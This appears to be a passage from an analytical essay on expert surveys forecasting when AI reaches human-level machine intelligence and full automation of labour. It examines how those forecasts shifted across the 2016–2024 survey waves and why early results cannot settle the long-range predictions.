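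Two cases do not establish a general bias. If forecasts are well calibrated, about half of all milestones should arrive before their 50% dates, so a fair assessment has to cover every milestone that was forecast. Milestones also tend to arrive together, because one advance, such as large language models, can make many of them possible within a few years. A run of early arrivals is therefore weaker evidence of bias than the same number of independent ones.

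The survey's milestones are hard to score. Grace and colleagues defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to. A task can be feasible before anyone has done it, so outsiders may not be able to tell when it became feasible. The team also kept every task from 2016 in the later surveys, including any it considered already achieved, so respondents could give a future date for something machines could already do.

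Of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, 15 had later predicted dates in the newer surveys, although AI had advanced considerably in the meantime. Predicted dates can move later without respondents becoming more pessimistic. If people answer "about ten years" in both 2016 and 2023, the predicted date moves from about 2026 to about 2033.

Researchers will soon be able to check most of the 2023 forecasts, because respondents gave all but six of the 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. The tasks include folding laundry and assembling LEGO from instructions as well as programming, so the results should show whether forecasts for physical tasks were as far off as some of those for mathematics and writing. That matters for FAOL, which includes manual work.

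### Why early results cannot test the tail

A respondent who underestimates AI's progress in mathematics may well underestimate its progress elsewhere, so early misses are a reason to suspect that the FAOL date is also too late, though they do not show by how much. The last occupation to become automatable may depend on abilities that no current benchmark measures, and people who forecast benchmarks well may be no better than others at predicting when AI will acquire those abilities.

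Years passing without full automation would also barely help to distinguish the curves. Several curves exactly fit the answers of the earlier respondent, who gave 10% within 20 years and 30% within 50. If full automation had not arrived after ten years, the evidence would favour the lognormal over the Weibull by a factor of only 1.01, the ratio of their chances of no arrival by then (96.8% ÷ 95.9%). After 50 years it would not favour any of the curves, since they all give a 70% chance of no arrival by then.

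Even a century of observation would not settle which curve is right. The Weibull that rises to 100% gives a 41% chance that full automation does not arrive within 100 years, and the one that levels off at 40% gives a 60% chance. Someone who initially considered the two equally plausible would put 59% on the capped curve after a century without full automation. An arrival within the first 50 years would also be weak evidence, because the two curves spread their probability over those years in much the same way.

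Probabilities of 10% are hard to test for a simpler reason: the event probably won't happen even if the probability is right. In the survey by Müller and Bostrom, the median respondent gave machines a 10% chance of matching a typical person in most professions by 2022. They did not, which is consistent with the forecast. The 2023 AI Impacts survey put the 10% date for HLMI at 2027, and that forecast will likewise remain plausible if the year passes without HLMI.

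### Revisions between survey waves

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 10% date for HLMI moved two years earlier and its 50% date 13 years earlier, while the 50% date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier. In the next survey, the FAOL date moved another 18 years earlier. The waiting times don't support the impression, given by these dates, that researchers changed their minds far more about FAOL than about HLMI.

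| Forecast | Wait in 2022 | Wait in 2023 | Change | Wait in 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% | 7 years | 4 years | −43% | not reported | – |
| HLMI, 50% | 38 years | 24 years | −37% | 18 years | −25% |
| FAOL, 50% | 142 years | 93 years | −35% | 74 years | −20% |

If every respondent in 2023 had expected each event to take 65% as long as respondents did in 2022, the waits of 7, 38 and 142 years would have become about 5, 25 and 92, close to the published figures. Shortening everyone's waits by the same proportion compresses the combined curve, so distant dates move by more years than near ones.

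The same effect would be much larger for more distant dates. If all forecast waits fell by another 22%, roughly the average change in the 2024 wave, the HLMI forecast would move about five years earlier and an 80% date of 2843 would move about 180 years earlier, to about 2664.

The two revisions in the 2024 wave also look similar in size when measured in probability instead of years. At the slopes of Adamczewski's 2023 curves, the 5-year move for HLMI and the 18-year move for FAOL each correspond to roughly nine percentage points, or fewer if the curves are flatter near 50%.

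### Sampling, a wider pool and real changes of opinion

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the change between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues tested the years that some respondents gave for a 50% chance of each milestone, and the difference was statistically significant for both HLMI (p = 0.0001) and FAOL (p = 0.0052). Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if opinion had not changed. The test uses the stated years directly, so curve fitting cannot have produced the result.

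The size of the change is less certain because the confidence interval for FAOL is wide and the 2022 sample was much smaller. The 2022 survey's date, 2164, was also later than the 2016 survey's. If 2164 was too late partly by chance, some of the 48-year fall was a return to normal. From 2016 to 2023, the FAOL date moved only 20 years earlier.

The wider pool of venues in 2023 can explain only a small part of a 48-year change, because the FAOL dates of researchers from the old and new venues were about six years apart. The venues stayed the same in 2024, but a smaller share of researchers responded. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues. If these researchers expect earlier dates than others, the 2024 figures are somewhat too late.

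The rest of the shift is probably a real change of opinion. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and forecasts for all four named occupations and for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks moved earlier. HLMI respondents who state probabilities usually give later dates, but in 2023 even their forecast reached 50% after 34 years, compared with 37 years for the combined forecast in 2022. But the published results compare groups of respondents, so they cannot show how many individuals changed their minds or by how much.

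Other forecasts also moved earlier. Grace and colleagues report that the median Metaculus forecast for artificial general intelligence was 2039 when measured in 2023 and 2031 when measured in 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats the agreement between surveys, prediction markets and models as a stronger signal than any one of them. That seems right, but the forecasts were not independent, because the forecasters all watched the same AI systems improve and could read each other's forecasts.

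The next revision may not be towards an earlier date. If researchers could predict that new evidence would move their forecasts earlier, they should move them now. The HLMI date has moved earlier in three consecutive waves, but if each direction were equally likely, three moves in the same direction would happen a quarter of the time. The FAOL date moved 28 years later, then 48 years earlier, then another 18 years earlier.
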